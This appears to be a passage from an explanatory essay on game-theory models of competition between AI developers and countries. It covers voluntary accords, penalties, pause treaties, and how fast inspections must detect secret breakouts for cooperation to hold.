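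At low risk, most developers refuse the agreement and race. At intermediate risk, the most successful strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish anyone who breaks it. At high risk, developers are careful without an agreement. The scheme thus reduces carelessness when being careless harms the developers, without suppressing it when it benefits them.

It works partly because developers willing to promise do not restrain themselves when a rival refuses, so a developer that stays out keeps its freedom but loses the chance to race against a careful rival. The penalty still has to be effective, because weak punishment lets developers that break their promises survive. Punishment by an outside institution gets similar results to punishment by the developers themselves, and it also works less well as the penalty shrinks.

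The White House accord is voluntary too, but it lacks the penalty that makes promises useful in this model. The model assumes that a developer immediately sees whether its rival was careless in the previous round, which is much easier than judging whether a real company's tests were good enough.

### How people behaved in the race

Later work put people into a similar race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* paired more than 330 participants for at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The experimenters set the maximum risk a careless player could run at 10, 60 or 90 percent.

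Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. They were more likely to be careless if their opponent had just been careless or if they had fallen behind. Those who began carelessly tended to stay careless. The experimenters had not planned these last comparisons in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the planned tests of risk.

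If companies behave similarly, a developer that sees a rival cut corners may do the same even when the danger is very high. A penalty that delays the offender could help by keeping careful developers from falling behind, but a fine paid months later would not.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested advanced language models on the same game and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did. Language models may therefore be poor substitutes for people in this kind of research.

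### How much delay an accord can survive

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger comes from capabilities running ahead of safety research. Two firms can avoid it by advancing capabilities no faster than safety research. Each firm sees the other's progress only when a model is released, after a fixed lag, and responds to any cheating by racing from then on.

Their formulas show how much the tolerable lag depends on the danger. Suppose each firm discounts profits at 100 percent a year. Racing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 67 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 33 percent, and safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. The table gives the longest lag at which both firms would still hold back:

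| Rate of disaster while capabilities are ahead of safety | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|
| 15 percent a year | None |
| 20 percent a year | 3 months |
| 25 percent a year | 10 months |
| 30 percent a year | 22 months |
| 35 percent a year | Any |

Firms tolerate more delay when the danger is greater because a disaster would end their profits. The public would want restraint at much lower risks than the firms would, because the firms ignore everyone else's losses. At 15 percent a year, even instant detection would not persuade the firms to hold back.

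Fast detection also helps when firms are already racing and each wants the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firm that holds out longer gains only the progress it makes before it learns that its rival has stopped. Faster detection reduces both this gain and how far firms can go past the point where they should have stopped.

### A pause with a shrinking response window

The same lag may be acceptable at the start of a pause but too long a year later. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan considers a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, and either can secretly resume improving its AI.

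Each country values its survival at 1 and full control of the most advanced AI at 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Pausing costs 0.2 and racing 0.8. If both pause, they share control equally, and each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 each |
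| One breaks out and the other does not respond | 3.2 for the country that breaks out, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

The penalty for a breakout is that the other country restarts its own programme. This threat is credible, because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting. But it must discover the breakout within the response window, w, before the other country's advantage is secure.

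Suppose monitoring produces an average of m discoveries a month. The chance that a breakout escapes notice for the whole window is e^(−mw). A country that breaks out then expects 3.2 with that probability and 1.0 otherwise, so it prefers to comply if

2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw).

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ, and it measures how tempting a breakout is. Monitoring must therefore be at least ξ/w. It also costs each country an amount η for each unit of m, and neither will pay more than it gains from the agreement. If C now stands for the payoff when both pause and R for the payoff when both race, an agreement is possible only if

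ξ/w ≤ (C − R)/η.

With η at 27, the right-hand side is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. The response window must then be at least 6.89 months.

The follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has just paused. As the pause goes on, both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Monitoring needed (discoveries a month) | Payoff from the agreement after monitoring costs |
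|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After two years, the agreement is worth less than the 1.0 each country would get from racing. Cooperation is supportable only until month 18.9, although the gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a breakout would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow after a year.

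Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart after a discovery, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would extend it to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Limiting the growth of computing power would also help, since cooperation would last only until month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months instead of six.

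Monitoring that deters a breakout does not necessarily stop one. At the lowest level of monitoring that deters a breakout, an attempt would still have a 68 percent chance of going unnoticed until it was too late. To cut that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 discoveries a month, more than three times what they are willing to pay for. A government that doubted its rival's rationality would want much more monitoring than the formula requires.

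The threat to restart also depends on racing being bad, but not too bad. In Gan's simulations of AI development, the chance of catastrophe in a race is about 80 percent, twice the figure in the payoffs above. At that level, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat would not be credible. Six months of safety research makes the threat credible again, but cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A penalty that didn't require the leader to join the race would not have this weakness.

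All these dates depend on invented national values and costs. The model also leaves out false alarms, which could restart a race between two countries that had both complied.

### Why equals have less time

If two rivals start level, a secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. If any lead is decisive, the response window w is zero, and so is the chance of discovery within it, 1 − e^(−mw), for any finite m. A breakout then earns 3.2 for certain, against 2.5 for compliance. More inspectors or better chips would not deter it, and only measures that stopped the work from starting would help.

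A more plausible assumption is that a decisive lead has to be of a certain size. Gan measures it by how far a developer would get at full speed from the start of the period he models:

| Lead needed to be decisive | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader can catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The leading American developers are probably closer to this case than to Gan's main example, so an accord among them may need faster inspections than a treaty between a clear leader and a distant follower.

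Overtaking a paused rival may not be decisive either. In Gan's main example, a follower that broke out on the first day of a 36-month pause would pass the leader after a year. But once ahead, it would have nobody to copy, and its research would be much slower than the leader's. Even if the leader waited out the full pause, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses the best human experts. In this example, the follower gains from breaking out only if it can make some lasting use of a temporary lead.

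### Three companies and a common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a related model to three companies in one country. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months if the companies race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

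The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan sets the rewards for winning so that the companies choose that speed. He then derives how much slower they would go under a common rule, and why. A company that delays by a month loses some of its chance of winning the commercial prize, while its rivals share the benefit of the lower risk. It will delay only if that reduces the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe) by at least 0.083. When the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, a cut of that size lowers it by about 2 percentage points. Under a common rule no company falls behind, so a cut of 0.0025 is enough.

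One company achieves little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the speed set by the common rule, its rivals cut the share of their computing power that they use for research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a reduction 27 percent as large as the common rule would bring.

It would take a large penalty to deter companies from breaking the common rule. By Gan's formulas, a company that broke the rule and finished a month sooner would raise its expected payoff by about 2.7 percent. If that payoff were a trillion dollars, the gain would be about $27 billion, or 9,000 times New York's maximum fine for a repeated safety violation.

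Gan also considers the White House accord, which leaves each company free to choose its speed. Suppose its audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The companies would respond by putting the other 75 percent into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54 percent. With the same safety effort and a common speed limit, the chance would be 4 percent. The benefit of a speed limit is smaller if AI is less dangerous. When the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the more dangerous case.

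Companies would also slow down if each published every advance immediately, because none could get ahead by racing. This would not require a fine, but foreign developers could use the published work too, and a company could still keep its best ideas secret.

### When one deviation could win for good

The two-developer example, with its payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, can show how much a possible permanent win matters. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a developer that deviates earns 5 at once. With probability q, it then wins the race and earns 8 in each later period, whatever the other developer does. Otherwise, the other developer retaliates and the deviator earns 1 in each later period.

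Compliance is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. Deviation is worth

5 + q × 72 + (1 − q) × 9 = 14 + 63q,

where 72 and 9 are the present values of earning 8 and 1 in every later period. Compliance therefore requires 30 ≥ 14 + 63q, so q must be no more than about 0.25. The limit was about 44 percent in the earlier example, where a successful breakout earned only 5 per period.

Patience helps much less than usual. Without the chance of a permanent win, a patient enough developer always complies. With that chance, even a developer that valued the future almost as much as the present would deviate if q were above 2/7, or about 29 percent, because patience makes a permanent victory more valuable as well as continued cooperation.

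A larger fine may not solve the problem if only a developer that fails pays it. At q = 0.5, the fine would have to be at least 31, more than the 30 a developer gets from complying forever. Few companies would deposit that much in advance, especially if an auditor's mistake could cost them the money.

Trade rarely creates this kind of temptation. A country that secretly subsidises its steel industry still needs customers abroad, and their governments can tax its steel when they find out. The subsidy may drive some foreign steelmakers out of business first, but it does not give the country the power to prevent retaliation. A developer might come closer to having that power if its AI could sabotage rivals' work or improve itself faster than they could catch up. It would then need little that its rivals could withhold.

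The opposing view is that leads in AI do not last. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, cites an estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival could catch up in about a year if the leader stopped. In his model of the three companies, a company that finishes a year before two equal rivals still has only a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize, because customers can switch to a later model. The 55 percent figure follows from the assumed speed of the race, so it is not independent evidence, but customers also switch to later products in other software markets.

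If the winner earns 8 for a limited time and 1 afterwards, the two-developer example gives very different results:

| How long the winner's advantage lasts | Chance of winning above which deviation pays |
|---|---|
| 2 periods | Deviation never pays |
| 4 periods | 74 percent |
| 8 periods | 45 percent |
| Forever | 25 percent |

If each period is three months, an advantage of four to eight months lasts between one and three periods. Deviating would then benefit a developer only if success were almost certain, and ordinary retaliation would be enough to deter most developers.

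However, past leads may be a poor guide to a secret breakout. In Gan's main example, the follower gets about 81 percent of its early progress by copying the leader, and rivals would find it harder to copy work they did not know about. The one-year estimate also assumes that the leader has stopped, whereas a developer that broke out would keep advancing.

A developer will act on its own estimate of q, the chance of a permanent win, and that estimate may be too high. If its managers put q at 40 percent, they will break the accord even if the true chance is 5 percent, and everyone else will bear the risk of the attempt. Inspectors who could interrupt a secret training run would reduce the true chance of success, and managers who knew this would have less reason to start one.
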